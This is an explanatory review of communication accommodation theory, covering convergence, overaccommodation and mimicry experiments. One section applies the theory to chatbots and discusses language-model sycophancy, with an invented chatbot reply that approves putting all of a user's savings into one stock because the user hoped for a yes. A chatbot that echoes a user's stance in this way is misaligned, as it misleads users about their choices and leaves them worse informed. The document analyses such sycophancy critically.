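# Partial and full mirroring of a listener, and what each does to a speaker's credibility

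## What does it mean to converge fully on a listener?

Communication accommodation theory, from social psychology, deals with how and why people adjust the way they communicate to suit a listener, and how the listener judges the adjustment. Howard Giles, then at the University of Bristol, began it in the early 1970s as speech accommodation theory. It first covered accents and the languages bilinguals choose when talking to each other. In *Towards a theory of interpersonal accommodation through language*, Giles, Taylor and Bourhis (1973) proposed from work with English and French Canadians that listeners think better of a speaker the more effort they believe the speaker has made to accommodate them. Researchers have since applied the theory to gesture, dress, e-mail and talk with machines.

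Convergence means changing how one communicates to become more like the other person. For example, at the 1973 Watergate hearings, John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, matched the formality of his language to that of four of the senators questioning him. Giles and Ogay (2007) write in *Communication Accommodation Theory* that he presumably did this to sound convincing. Divergence means moving away from the other person. If a young man suggests meeting "around 3:30" and his elder agrees to 15:30, the elder has diverged. Maintenance means keeping one's usual manner whoever is listening.

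Speakers can misjudge their listeners and converge on the people they expected to meet. Giles and Ogay recall that one of them went to a meeting of heads of physical sciences in his usual casual clothes and found a room full of dark suits. The next week he wore a suit to meet the heads of social sciences, who had come in sweaters and jeans. The same mistake happens in speech, so the theory separates what a speaker intends from what an observer could measure and from what the listener perceives.

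Listeners usually reward convergence, and the theory gives two reasons. People tend to like those who resemble them (similarity-attraction). Speech in a familiar vocabulary and at a familiar pace is also easier to follow, and it makes the speaker more predictable, which lowers anxiety. In *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory*, Giles (2016) reports that researchers have linked convergence to listeners finding the speaker more attractive, intelligible, competent and credible, and complying more readily with requests.

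Why speakers converge is less securely established than what they gain from it. Giles, Coupland and Coupland acknowledged in *Communication, context, and consequence* (1991) that the approval motive was largely an inference: convergence wins approval, so speakers are plausibly seeking it. But salespeople converge on customers more than customers converge on them, and wanting the customer's money explains that well enough without any wish to be liked.

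Converging can also have drawbacks for the speaker. A student who adopts a professor's way of talking may seem competent but feel less like himself, and other students who overhear may call him a traitor. Speakers also can't always converge fully. Most people who learn a language late never acquire a native accent, and nobody can match another person's gaze by e-mail. According to Giles and Ogay, listeners consider how well the speaker commands the language, how much effort the speaker made and what outside pressure the speaker was under before deciding what the convergence, or the lack of it, meant.

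### Two meanings of "partial"

Researchers use "partial convergence" to mean two different things, and much of the disagreement over whether it works better than full convergence depends on which meaning they use.

One meaning concerns distance on a single feature. Suppose a speaker normally talks at 50 words a minute and the partner talks at 100. A speaker who speeds up to 75 has converged partially, and one who speeds up to 100 has converged fully. It helps to write this as the share of the gap that the speaker closes:

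share closed = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (partner's rate − old rate)

At 75 words a minute the share is 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. At 100 it is 1. A speaker who stays at 50 scores 0, which is maintenance, and one who slows to 40 scores −0.2, which is divergence. At 120 words a minute the share is 1.4, so the speaker has overshot. Giles raised this possibility in 1971, and it is called hyperconvergence. It can be deliberate. If an old school friend who speaks a broader dialect than you do teases you for having become aloof, you might answer in a dialect broader than your friend's, to show that you belong to the place even more than your friend does.

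Full convergence can also refer to how many features the speaker matches. Someone can copy a partner's pace exactly without changing accent, vocabulary or posture. Accommodation theorists call a shift on one feature unimodal and a shift on several multimodal. How far a speaker shifts is independent of how many features are involved, so a speaker can match one feature completely or move halfway toward the listener on six. A speaker can also converge on some features while diverging on others.

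An experiment in which a speaker who already matches the listener's pace also matches their accent tests something different from one in which the speaker goes from half-matching the pace to fully matching it. If listeners dislike the speaker who adds the accent, they may be reacting to the amount of matching or just to the accent. The 1979 experiment by Giles and Smith, which Giles cites as evidence that people do not always appreciate full convergence, varied the number of features matched.

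"Full" is also less definite on this second scale. A speaker can match a listener's speech rate exactly, but nobody has a complete list of the features of a person's speech, so in practice full convergence across features means matching every feature the experimenter chose to vary.

Neither scale measures whether the listener minds. Overaccommodation is adjustment that the listener feels goes further than is wanted or appropriate. Because this is the listener's judgment, halfway convergence can count as overaccommodation if the listener wanted none, and a speaker can hyperconverge without anyone noticing. Overaccommodation doesn't require copying the listener. A nurse who uses baby talk with a capable elderly patient is overaccommodating, but has adjusted to a stereotype of old people rather than to the way the patient talks.

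### Style and stance

Giles, Coupland and Coupland list opinions among the features on which people converge, along with speech rate, pauses, head nods and posture. Grouping them together is harmless for many purposes, since agreeing with people and talking like them are both ways to get closer. But speakers can converge on a listener's language while diverging in what they say. In Montreal in the 1970s, French Canadian shoppers would sometimes address an English-speaking shop assistant in fluent English to ask for a French-speaking one.

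Style is how something is said, including accent, pace, vocabulary, formality, and punctuation. Stance is the position taken on the subject. Mirroring means matching a listener's style, stance, or both. In an invented example, a user writes to a chatbot, "putting all my savings in one stock, its up 40% since june lol. smart right?" The four possible replies below show the combinations.

| | Agrees with the user | Disagrees with the user |
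|---|---|---|
| **Copies the user's style** | "yeah smart lol, 40% since june is wild. go for it" | "40% is wild lol but nah, not all of it. one bad week n its your whole savings" |
| **Keeps a formal style** | "Yes. The stock has performed strongly since June, and committing your savings to it is a sound decision." | "I would advise against this. A single company's shares can fall sharply, and recent gains say little about future ones." |

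Both meanings of "partial" apply within each row and column. A reply could drop the capitals but keep the apostrophes. It could move halfway toward the user's stance by recommending that they put half the savings into the stock, or it could agree that the stock is good but disagree about how much to invest.

Warmth is separate from copying. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar grid, built around a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. The rows distinguish receptive replies, which acknowledge the user's view and engage with it, from dismissive ones. In a receptive reply, the model can say that it is easy to see why someone would like the poem and then discuss its flaws, without copying any of the user's phrases.

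An independent stance is a position that depends on the evidence and would be the same whoever asked. A single reply can't show that a source has one. If the stock were a sensible place for all of the user's savings, a chatbot with an independent stance would also say "go for it." To test the chatbot, another user could describe the same stock and the same savings but end with "dumb idea right?" If the chatbot now agrees, its first answer reflected the first user's opinion.

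### Being believed and being informative

Perceived credibility is how competent and trustworthy listeners judge a source to be. When accommodation researchers report that convergence raises credibility, they mean that people gave higher ratings. Informativeness is how much an answer should change the belief of a listener who understands how it was produced. No rating scale measures informativeness, because it depends on how the source's answers vary with the facts.

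A speaker can seem credible without being informative. A chatbot that tells every hopeful investor that the plan is smart may strike its users as knowledgeable and trustworthy. But it would say the same of a bad plan, so a user who knew this would learn nothing from its approval (in probability terms, the approval has a likelihood ratio of 1). A chatbot that contradicted everyone would be just as uninformative, and probably less popular. A broker who approves only of good plans is worth listening to even if he is rude, because his approval is evidence that a plan is good.

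Copying a listener's style reduces informativeness much less than copying their stance. The casual "nah, not all of it" and the formal "I would advise against this" carry the same advice, although tone is one way a speaker signals how serious a warning is, and "lol" may make it seem less serious. A chatbot can change its punctuation for every user and still base its recommendations on the evidence, but not if the recommendations also change with the user.

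### What is different about a chatbot

For a person, convergence takes attention and skill, and listeners give credit for the effort. A chatbot can match a style of writing with almost no effort, and it tends to do so. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied logs of real ChatGPT conversations from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period and found that the model matched its users' function words (pronouns, articles, negations and the like) about twice as much as users matched the model's, and their nouns over three times as much. The size of this gap may not hold for current systems, because those models are old and Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, found less convergence in larger models and in instruction-trained ones. Even so, a chatbot doesn't face the social risks that restrain a human speaker, since it has no native dialect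 to abandon and no friends to accuse it of disloyalty.

It isn't obvious how users will judge convergence that takes no effort. If listeners reward effort, they should give less credit for effortless matching. But Giles and Gardikiotis (2025) suggest in *Communication Accommodation Theory* that people may believe a robot is making an effort to adjust even when it adjusts too much.

Users may also not notice that a chatbot has adjusted to them, because noticing convergence requires knowing how the speaker talked before. People who hear a colleague suddenly adopt their accent know how the colleague sounded yesterday. But someone who opens a chatbot and gets breezy lower-case replies may never have seen its default manner, and may conclude that it simply writes that way. Giles and Gardikiotis make a related point when they contrast personalization, in which a system adapts to its users without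 telling them, with customization, in which users choose the settings themselves. The accommodation literature is mostly about speakers whose listeners have at least some idea of how they normally talk, so applying its results to chatbots requires care.

The same problem is worse for stance, because a user who doesn't know what the chatbot would have told someone else can't tell whether it agrees with them or is just repeating their view. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. The word comes from human flattery, but the analogy is loose. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that a human sycophant wants something, while a model's sycophancy comes from its training data and the objectives its developers optimized. Human flattery also often has bystanders who can ridicule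 it, whereas usually only the person being flattered reads a chatbot's flattery.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Nearly all the experts thought sycophancy was a significant problem, but they differed substantially over which behaviors count. Most included siding with a user's claims and open flattery, and they were split over softened feedback and a comforting tone. The choice of definition changes results. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic of the models tested on a benchmark of whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on one that looks at validation and framing in personal advice.

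Some earlier work went further and treated repeating a user's stylistic patterns as a type of sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) argues for a narrower rule with three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as an opinion or a leading question; the reply must shift toward that cue; and the shift must make the reply a worse guide to the truth, for instance by dropping a correction or a relevant alternative. A friendly tone or stylistic adaptation alone does not meet the second condition. This is a position paper with a pilot of 48 items, so it offers a proposal more than a finding, but its rule is useful for separating style from stance. By that rule, the formal "sound decision" in the invented exchange is sycophantic if the chatbot wrote it because the user was hoping for a yes, even though it doesn't copy the user's style. The casual "nah,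 not all of it" is not sycophantic, even with the "lol".

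## Did the first experiments show that partial convergence is rated best?

One early experiment did show this for the number of features a speaker matches. Its listeners preferred a speaker who matched them on two features to the same speaker matching them on three. There is less evidence on how far to move along a single feature, and most of it shows only that matching the listener is rated better than not matching.

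### Eight versions of one talk

Giles and Smith (1979), in *Accommodation theory*, used recordings of a Canadian speaker describing Ontario's schools. They prepared eight versions, covering every combination of convergence toward the listeners on message content, pronunciation and speech rate, from none to all three. Converging on content presumably meant fitting the description to what the audience already knew about schools.

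In the 2016 chapter, Giles recounts that listeners found the version that converged on all three features (content, speech rate and pronunciation) patronizing and rated it badly. They preferred the version that converged only on content and speech rate. In other summaries, listeners liked convergence on speech rate combined with either content or pronunciation. Giles ran the experiment, which is a reason to prefer his account, but he wrote it 37 years later and gives neither the number of listeners nor the size of the differences.

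In their 1991 review, Giles and colleagues cite the experiment among studies in which listeners preferred similar speakers to dissimilar ones. Here, listeners rated the similar speakers as more effective communicators, so the experiment wasn't evidence against convergence as such. Both readings can be right if ratings rise as the speaker matches the listener more closely, then fall when the match is complete.

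Giles and Smith explained the fall by proposing that people have different tolerance levels for convergence. A listener welcomes more convergence up to that level and judges the speaker less favorably for going beyond it. The idea soon became part of the theory. In their 2005 history of the theory, Gallois, Ogay and Giles list a 1982 proposition that listeners evaluate convergence positively if they perceive the speaker to be at "an optimal sociolinguistic distance" and credit the speaker with good intent. Later versions tied the limit less to the individual listener. Giles and Ogay write that listeners have expectations about the best level of convergence, which they take from social norms and from stereotypes of the speaker's group.

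Giles was more tentative at the time. *A New Approach to the Dynamics of Speech*, his overview from the same year as the experiment, left the most effective size of a shift for future research.

### Too many features, or the wrong one?

The only difference between the version that matched everything and the version that matched content and rate was pronunciation. Listeners may have disliked having a third feature matched, or they may have disliked just the borrowed accent.

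The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how hard it is to tell these apart. One set of listeners likes the first two matches and dislikes the third, regardless of which features are matched. The other set adds one point each for matched content and matched rate, and subtracts two points for a matched accent.

| What the speaker matches | Listeners who dislike a third match | Listeners who dislike a borrowed accent |
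|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Content | 4 | 4 |
| Rate | 4 | 4 |
| Pronunciation | 4 | 1 |
| Content and rate | 5 | 5 |
| Content and pronunciation | 5 | 2 |
| Rate and pronunciation | 5 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

Both sets of listeners give 5 to the version that matches content and rate, and 3 to the version that matches all three features. They differ only on the versions in which the speaker borrows the accent without matching both other features, so it matters which summary of the experiment is correct. If the version matching rate and pronunciation did well, listeners had no general objection to the accent, but if only the one matching content and rate did well, they may have had one. Neither summary fits a simple rule that listeners accept up to two matched features, because then matching content and pronunciation should have done as well as the other pairs.

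Statisticians would test here for a three-way interaction, meaning that the combined effect of two features depends on the third. For the listeners who dislike a third match, borrowing the accent adds one point unless the speaker has already matched both content and rate, in which case it subtracts two. For the listeners who dislike the accent, it always subtracts two points, so there is no interaction. Finding an interaction would therefore rule out a plain dislike of borrowed accents, but it wouldn't establish a limit on the number of features a speaker can match. Listeners might accept their own accent from someone who still sounds foreign in other ways, and object only when it completes an impersonation (a University of York teaching page remarks that a wholesale shift of accent or style would be parody).

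The tolerance explanation can fit any of these patterns if some features use up more tolerance than others. Suppose that matching content uses 2 units of a listener's tolerance, matching rate uses 1 and matching pronunciation uses 3. A listener with a limit of 3 will accept content and rate together but no other pair. A listener with a limit of 4 will also accept rate and pronunciation. Neither will accept all three, which use 6 units. The same weights therefore fit both summaries with a small change in the limit. This makes the explanation hard to refute unless someone measures the limits separately, before collecting the ratings.

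There is also good reason to think that pronunciation differs from other features, because accents carry prestige, and prestige can outweigh similarity. In an experiment by Giles and Kathryn Farrar, an interviewer gave women on a lower-middle-class housing estate in the London region a questionnaire about inflation. She spoke to half of them in a BBC-type accent and to the other half in a mild London accent, which was presumably nearer to their own. The women who heard the BBC accent wrote 49% more.

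Complete convergence can also fail because of what the speaker converges toward. Giles and colleagues describe black West Indian immigrants in a British city who adopted the local working-class accent so completely that they sounded like local white people. The white residents were trying to lose that accent themselves, so they heard the immigrants as moving away from them rather than converging.

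Some features also please listeners whether or not they match anything. The same review covers a study by Gallois and Callan of how closely people in Australia, including recent immigrants, followed the typical nonverbal manner of Anglo-Australians. People who followed it well got moderately favourable ratings for qualities such as kindness and friendliness. The best ratings went to people who departed from it by smiling more, making more eye contact and speaking more softly. Raters liked these behaviours in themselves, but a plot of ratings against similarity alone could have suggested that they preferred partial convergence.

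The Ontario experiment is particularly vulnerable to such problems because it used only one speaker and one topic. If the speaker did the accent slightly badly, the listeners may have been objecting to a poor performance. The topic may matter too. The listeners had all been to school, so adapting an account of schools to them could sound condescending in a way that adapting directions to the station would not. Testing these possibilities would require repeating the comparison with several speakers and topics, not just recruiting more listeners.

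### Halting English in Montreal

In the 1973 study that launched the theory, the speaker who sounded most like his listeners was not rated best either. Giles and colleagues tested 80 bilingual English Canadians in four groups. Each participant listened to a French Canadian's taped description of a picture and tried to draw it.

Giles later described how the experimenter pretended to start the tape too early, so that listeners overheard the speaker getting his instructions. The speaker learned that a bilingual English Canadian would hear him and that he could use whichever language he liked. Listeners therefore knew that he had a choice and that he knew they would understand either language.

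The four groups heard the same man describe the same harbour scene in different ways:

- entirely in French
- in a mixture of French and English
- in fluent English with a French-Canadian accent
- in halting but comprehensible English, with many pauses and a few grammatical mistakes

The researchers expected each version to suggest more effort than the one before, and so to earn the speaker better ratings. The results supported this prediction. Listeners considered the halting speaker the most considerate and the most concerned with bridging the gap between English and French Canadians.

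The listeners also returned his effort when they described a second picture for him to draw. More of those who had heard him struggle used French than in any other group. The researchers counted 14 kinds of convergence. Some people gave the whole description in French, some used French only for a greeting and a farewell, and some promised in English to speak slowly. Most of those who had heard only French replied in English without apologizing for it.

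Degree of convergence doesn't explain this well. The fluent and the halting speaker had both switched completely to the listeners' language, and the fluent one sounded more like the listeners, who presumably didn't hesitate or make grammatical mistakes in English. If listeners had judged speakers only by similarity, they should have rated the fluent one highest.

Perceived effort would explain why listeners found a man struggling through a description in English more considerate than one who kept slipping back into French. A general preference for partial convergence would not, because the mixture of French and English was partial, and halting English can also be called partial, since it matches the language but not the fluency. The study therefore doesn't show that partial convergence is rated best.

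The evidence for effort has weaknesses too. Making a speaker less fluent changes more than how hard he seems to be trying. It may also make him seem modest or make listeners feel sorry for him. Considerateness also differs from credibility, so a listener might admire the man for trying and still prefer medical advice from a fluent speaker.

Effort alone also cannot explain why listeners disliked the fullest version of the Ontario talk. Matching three features takes more effort than matching two, so listeners should have rated that version highest if only effort counted. Their beliefs about why the speaker made the effort must also matter. In a follow-up with Lise Simard and Donald Taylor, Giles found that people responded very favourably to convergence when they attributed it to a wish to break down cultural barriers, and less favourably when they thought the situation had forced it on the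 speaker.

Giles tells a story in which listeners reacted differently to the same speech because they inferred a different motive. An American friend moved to Montreal and kept his United States license plates. He always asked for petrol in English, so his degree of convergence was zero throughout. French-Canadian attendants were kind about it at first, since they didn't expect a visitor to know French. After a few months he had to switch to Quebec plates, and the same attendants took him for an English Canadian and his English as an insult.

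"Patronizing" is also partly a judgment of motive, since it implies talking down to someone. The 1982 proposition requires both a suitable distance and good intent, and can therefore fit both experiments. The halting French Canadian was clearly trying, and his accent and mistakes left him recognizably French Canadian. The Ontario speaker who matched everything may have come too close, or may have seemed to have the wrong attitude. Neither experiment varied distance and motive separately, so they can't show which one mattered to listeners.

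### How far to move on one feature

None of this shows how much a slow speaker should speed up for a fast listener. Reviewers usually cite a 1982 paper by Street for the difference between partial and full shifts on one feature, but the words-per-minute figures they give with it only illustrate the distinction. Neither Giles and colleagues (1991) nor Giles (2016) reports any finding from Street's paper about which kind of shift listeners preferred.

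Bradac, Mulac and House (1988), in *Lexical diversity and magnitude of convergent versus divergent style shifting*, seem at first to have tested whether partial convergence is rated best. Lexical diversity is the variety of a speaker's vocabulary, which researchers commonly measure by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. Their speakers shifted from .92 to either .82 or .72. On the common measure, that is a drop from 46 different words in every 50 to either 41 or 36.

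Giles and colleagues describe the shifts to .82 and .72 as full shifts, one moderate and one large. For a speaker who starts at .92 and matches a partner at .82, the share of the gap closed is (.82 − .92) ÷ (.82 − .92) = 1. For one who matches a partner at .72, it is (.72 − .92) ÷ (.72 − .92), which is also 1. Moving to .82 would be partial convergence only if the partner were at .72, and the share would then be .5. The two conditions therefore compare a smaller full shift with a larger one, rather than partial convergence with full convergence.

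The results the review reports from this experiment favour convergence. Listeners responded very favourably to speakers who lowered their lexical diversity to match a partner, even though a less varied vocabulary generally has less prestige. The reviewers add a caution, citing an earlier study by Bradac and Mulac (1984).

There is direct evidence that matching a listener's speech rate helps a speaker. In *The Effects of Vocalics and Nonverbal Sensitivity on Compliance*, Buller and Aune (1988) mainly studied how a speaker's tone of voice and a listener's skill at reading such cues together affect whether the listener agrees to help. According to Giles and colleagues, a man spoke to slow-talking and fast-talking people, either at their own rate or at a different one. Those who heard their own rate found him more intimate and more "immediate", meaning that his manner suggested closeness, and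 were more likely to volunteer when he asked for help. Giles and Ogay cite a follow-up, *The effects of speech rate similarity on compliance* (Buller, LePoire, Aune and colleagues, 1992), as finding that a similar speech rate makes speakers more attractive and better at getting people to comply.

It was important that the Ontario experiment included listeners who talked slowly as well as listeners who talked fast, because a speaker's pace can affect listeners whether or not it matches their own. *Talking fast and changing attitudes* (1983) reported that the relation between speech rate, credibility and persuasion is more complicated than some earlier research had suggested, and did not support the idea that a faster speaker persuades by seeming more credible. If all the listeners had talked fast, a preference for fast speakers could have meant that they liked hearing their own rate or just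 that they liked fast speech. With both groups, the same pace matches one and not the other, which helps separate the two explanations.

Buller and Aune did not contradict Giles and Smith, however. They tested matching on speech rate alone, whereas the Ontario listeners objected to a speaker who had matched three features at once. The reported comparison also has no condition with partial convergence. Suppose a speaker normally talks at 100 words a minute and the listener at 200. If the listener prefers 200 to 100, we still don't know whether they would have liked 170 more. Finding a best point between no convergence and a full match takes at least three speeds, and preferably a fourth that overshoots the listener's own.

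Of the early studies, Street's from 1984 comes closest to measuring credibility. He found that professional interviewers considered student interviewees more competent when the students converged toward them on speech rate and on how quickly they answered. The result shows no sign of a penalty for converging too much. But it is a correlation, and capable students may find it easier to keep up with an interviewer.

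### Later support, and the problem of measurement

In a 2016 chapter, Giles argued that people do not always appreciate full convergence, still relying mainly on the 1979 experiment. The chapter also cites work on people speaking a foreign language. Preston argued in 1981 that native speakers often distrust foreigners who speak like natives and find such fluency controlling. Ross and Shortreed observed in 1990 that foreigners who speak Japanese in Japan sometimes get answers in English.

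These cases are suggestive, but they involve outsiders who cross a boundary between groups. Native speakers who feel strongly about that boundary might resent a fluent foreigner but not mind close matching by one of their own. The Japanese speakers who replied in English may have been keeping the foreigner at a distance, as Giles suggests, or they may have been converging toward the foreigner in turn.

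These studies are also hard to combine because they measured different things. The Montreal researchers reported how considerate the speaker seemed, and the Ontario listeners found one version patronizing. Buller and Aune's listeners rated intimacy and immediacy. A speaker could score well on some of these measures and badly on others, and none of them is the same as credibility.

Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles (2025) say in *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research* that this is a problem for the whole field. They contrast a 1988 study, which measured accommodation by counting words, interruptions, pauses and laughs, with a 2000 study, which asked grandchildren whether a grandparent had been respectful, affectionate and attentive. A reader new to the field might wonder whether the two measured the same thing. Such differences can change the size of the effects researchers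 find and make studies hard to compare.

Fowler and colleagues also define overaccommodation by the listener's judgment, which can make the tolerance explanation circular. If the listener's dislike is the only evidence that a speaker exceeded the listener's limit, then saying that the speaker went too far just restates the dislike. The Ontario result is open to this objection because listeners' sense that the speaker was patronizing and their low ratings may both reflect the same reaction.

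To make measurement more consistent, Fowler and colleagues gathered about 500 questionnaire items from earlier research and sorted the usable ones into ten categories, including convergence, inappropriate adjustment and the speaker's apparent motives. They tested the items on 416 people and found six underlying factors. The same six appeared in a second sample of 398 people. A third study, with 356 people, showed that the questionnaire also works when people report on their own behaviour. The items suit many kinds of conversation, so researchers could ask listeners the same questions in Montreal and in a study of speech rate.

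A proper test of tolerance levels could use a questionnaire of this kind, but it would also need different recordings. Several speakers would each record versions with no, halfway and full convergence on one feature, and then versions with every combination of features. Before hearing any of them, listeners would say how much adjustment they expected from such a speaker. Afterwards they would report whether they had noticed any, why they thought the speaker had done it, and how competent and trustworthy the speaker seemed. If listeners who expected more adjustment also gave their best ratings to closer matches, that would be evidence for tolerance levels that doesn't come from the ratings they are supposed to explain.

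## When does copying someone sound like mockery, and when does it work?

Copying seems to put people off mainly when it doesn't suit the relationship, for example when a boss picks up a subordinate's way of talking or a stiff interviewer starts mirroring your posture. Two other common explanations are that the speaker has borrowed something that marks a group he isn't in, and that the listener has noticed the copying. The evidence about groups is mixed, and much of it is anecdotal. Researchers know little about listeners who notice, because they usually leave those listeners out of the analysis.

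### Features that mark a group

Listeners can often tell where someone comes from by their accent or language, so a speaker who adopts another group's may seem to claim he belongs to it. This would explain Preston's finding that native speakers often distrust foreigners who sound native. Giles and Ogay also cite Preston as finding that learners don't always want to sound native, so partial mirroring may suit both groups.

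The English replies that Ross and Shortreed observed in Japan are ambiguous, but a case from Spain is clearer. In 1989 Woolard described a norm that people should speak Catalan only with other Catalans. Castilian speakers who tried speaking Catalan often got a reply in Castilian. That reply counts as convergence because it was in the outsider's own language, but Giles and Ogay interpret it as a way of keeping outsiders in their place. The case shows how people replied, but not how they rated the speaker.

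Listeners can also respond well when a speaker crosses a group boundary. Genesee and Bourhis compared language switching in Montreal and Quebec City in 1988 and, according to Giles and colleagues, showed that converging toward a less prestigious minority sometimes earns a speaker considerable praise. The response seems to depend on whether listeners regard the language as theirs. French-speaking Swiss learn standard German at school, but many Swiss Germans identify with their own dialect and would rather risk speaking French than have someone address them in standard German.

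Gallois and Callan's study of nonverbal manner in Australia found that closeness to the Anglo-Australian norm predicted people's ratings much better than their actual behaviours did. The best ratings went to people who departed from the norm in attractive ways, but raters marked down those who departed from it without those attractive habits. Matching the norm therefore helped, even though attractive departures did better, so the study isn't evidence of a penalty for matching.

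Hornsey and Gallois came closer to testing the group explanation in 1998. They collected ratings of Australian and Chinese speakers who converged toward or diverged from either an Australian's personal style or typical Australian speech. Gallois, Ogay and Giles report that some raters responded more to personal matching and others to group matching. This result is more mixed than we would expect if people generally resented outsiders who borrow their group's features. In that case, the Chinese speakers should have lost favour by adopting typical Australian speech but not by adopting one person's habits. A borrowed accent may therefore offend some listeners and leave others indifferent, even when they belong to the same group.

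### Copying someone with less power

People generally expect subordinates to converge toward superiors. When a professor adopts students' slang, the students may find it suspicious or condescending.

Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2017), in *Linguistic Style Accommodation Shapes Impression Formation and Rapport in Computer-Mediated Communication*, tested this with students who chatted online in pairs for five minutes at a time. "Workers" pitched business ideas to "judges", who could award them extra money. In the first study, 13 workers each talked to 13 judges, for a total of 169 conversations, and another 28 students discussed the ideas as equals. In the second, 30 students had 162 conversations, swapping roles halfway through.

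The researchers measured how people used function words such as "the", "I" and "but". Two people may happen to use these at similar rates without either adjusting, so the researchers first calculated each person's average use of nine kinds of function word across all their chats. They then scored how far the person moved from that average toward (positive) or away from (negative) a particular partner.

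Among equals, each extra point in a person's matching score went with a rise in the partner's rapport rating of .85 in one half of the group and .61 in the other. Workers who matched judges were rated neither significantly better nor significantly worse. But when judges matched workers, each extra point went with a fall in rapport of 1.99 in the first study and 2.25 in the second. Workers also found these judges less likeable, but only in the first study, and less appealing to work with, but only in the second.

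The fall in rapport, 1.99 points for each point of matching, is smaller than it looks because a whole point of matching is a very large difference. The judges' average matching scores in the first study had a standard deviation of only .14. Two judges who differed by that much would differ in rapport by about .28 points (.14 × 1.99). Rapport ratings averaged about 15, with a standard deviation of about 3.6, so that is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Scores for single conversations presumably vary more than averages, so the effect within one conversation could be larger.

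Judges weren't matching too much, either. In the first study, the average judge moved slightly away from the workers' style, with a score of −.23, while the two halves of the equal group averaged −.21 and −.24. So judges lost favour for matching at about the same level where equals gained it. A fixed limit on how much matching people will tolerate can't explain this, although a limit that depends on the speaker's rank could. Muir and colleagues suggest that judges may also have matched content or message length, like the speaker in the Giles and Smith experiment who matched everything, but the study didn't measure either.

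Muir and colleagues assigned the roles at random, but they didn't control how much anyone matched their partner's language. A judge with little to say might have drifted toward the worker's phrasing, and the worker might have disliked the dull conversation rather than the matching. Workers probably also had a vague sense that the judge wasn't acting like a judge. It's hard to believe that they heard mockery in a judge's use of articles and pronouns.

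Other research supports that reading. In a 2003 experiment by Tiedens and Fragale, people who faced someone with a dominant posture tended to adopt a submissive one, and vice versa. They reported liking the other person more and feeling more comfortable when their postures were opposite than when they copied each other. Curhan and Pentland found in 2007 that mimicry helped lower-status people in a negotiation exercise but not higher-status people. Muir and colleagues also cite a 1991 study in which defendants could take a lawyer's shift to informal language as patronizing.

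The benefit for people with less power isn't reliable, however. *Characterising the Linguistic Chameleon* (Muir, Joinson and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar exercise done face to face, with 144 conversations between people of unequal power and 64 between equals. Low-power people who matched more in these conversations got better ratings for rapport and attractiveness, but that advantage disappeared in online chat.

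Superiors can sometimes adopt the speech style of people below them without seeming condescending. Emperor Hirohito had never addressed his subjects before Japan's defeat in the Second World War. Afterwards he travelled the country for years, speaking in a gentle, informal style, often apparently to excess, and the public approved overwhelmingly. Giles and Ogay explain that people took it as a sign of comradeship and shared hardship. One famous case proves little about bosses in general, but Hirohito succeeded despite an enormous gap in rank, which suggests that downward convergence fails because of how people interpret it.

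### Copying that contradicts a person's manner

The way a person behaves can create expectations, just as rank can. In *You Give Me the Chills*, Leander, Chartrand and Bargh (2012) had an experimenter meet 40 undergraduates one at a time for a task in which they described photographs. To create different expectations, she was chummy with some, using words like "awesome", and formal with others. Within each group, she subtly copied some students' posture and fidgeting and avoided copying the others.

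Afterwards the students answered questions about how warm or cold they felt, including, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Social Psychology A Chilly Reception*, how cold they thought the room was. They felt colder when the friendly experimenter hadn't copied them and when the formal one had. In two further studies, people felt colder when the copying was inappropriate, regardless of how much there was. The standards for what was appropriate varied with people's own personalities in one study and with racial differences in the other.

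Explanations based on tolerance levels can be circular, but this design avoids that problem because the experimenter's manner set the students' expectations before anyone gave a rating. The researchers could therefore predict which students would react badly to the same behaviour. Too much copying can't explain the result, because the friendly experimenter did worse when not copying at all.

The evidence is still weak. Forty students divided evenly over four conditions makes ten in each, and feeling cold is an odd measure of dislike or distrust. Leander told HuffPost's *Creepy People Try To Seem Normal But Fail, Scientists Say* that people often feel cold when their social lives become uncomfortable, but related findings about temperature have not held up well. *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth* makes a small study in the same area harder to rely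 on without a replication, though it doesn't refute Leander's result because it concerns the opposite direction, from physical warmth to friendliness.

### Close copying that people like

Copying someone's words very closely need not offend them. Van Baaren and colleagues found in 2003 that waitresses got bigger tips when they repeated orders word for word, as Muir and colleagues mention in their 2016 paper. Repeating an order is full convergence on wording, and customers almost certainly notice it.

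Later field experiments had similar results. In *The chameleon effect in customer relationship management*, Kulesza and colleagues studied verbal copying by staff in a chain hotel and a chain grocery shop, with samples of 46 and 120. Customers whose words the staff copied were more satisfied than a control group, and they thought better of the employee, the product and the whole organization. Tips and satisfaction ratings are not the same as credibility, but an employee who seemed to be mocking customers should have done badly on both.

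Experiments with human mimics have a common weakness, though, because a person who has learned to copy someone may also smile more, look at them more or respond more promptly. The mimic also knows which participants to copy and may treat them differently in other ways. Repeating an order also assures the customer that the waitress heard correctly, a benefit unrelated to similarity.

With an avatar, researchers can vary the copying alone. In *Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005), a computer-controlled figure in virtual reality presented an argument. It repeated some participants' own head movements four seconds later, and for others it played back another participant's movements. People found the copying figure more persuasive and rated its personal traits more highly. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the sample was 69, with the eight who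 noticed the copying left out.

This experiment comes closer than most mimicry experiments to measuring credibility. It also tested nearly full convergence on one feature, since the figure copied the movements exactly after a delay. Later attempts to get the same benefit from avatars had mixed results. Verberne and colleagues, for example, found that copying increased liking and trust for one avatar but not significantly for another.

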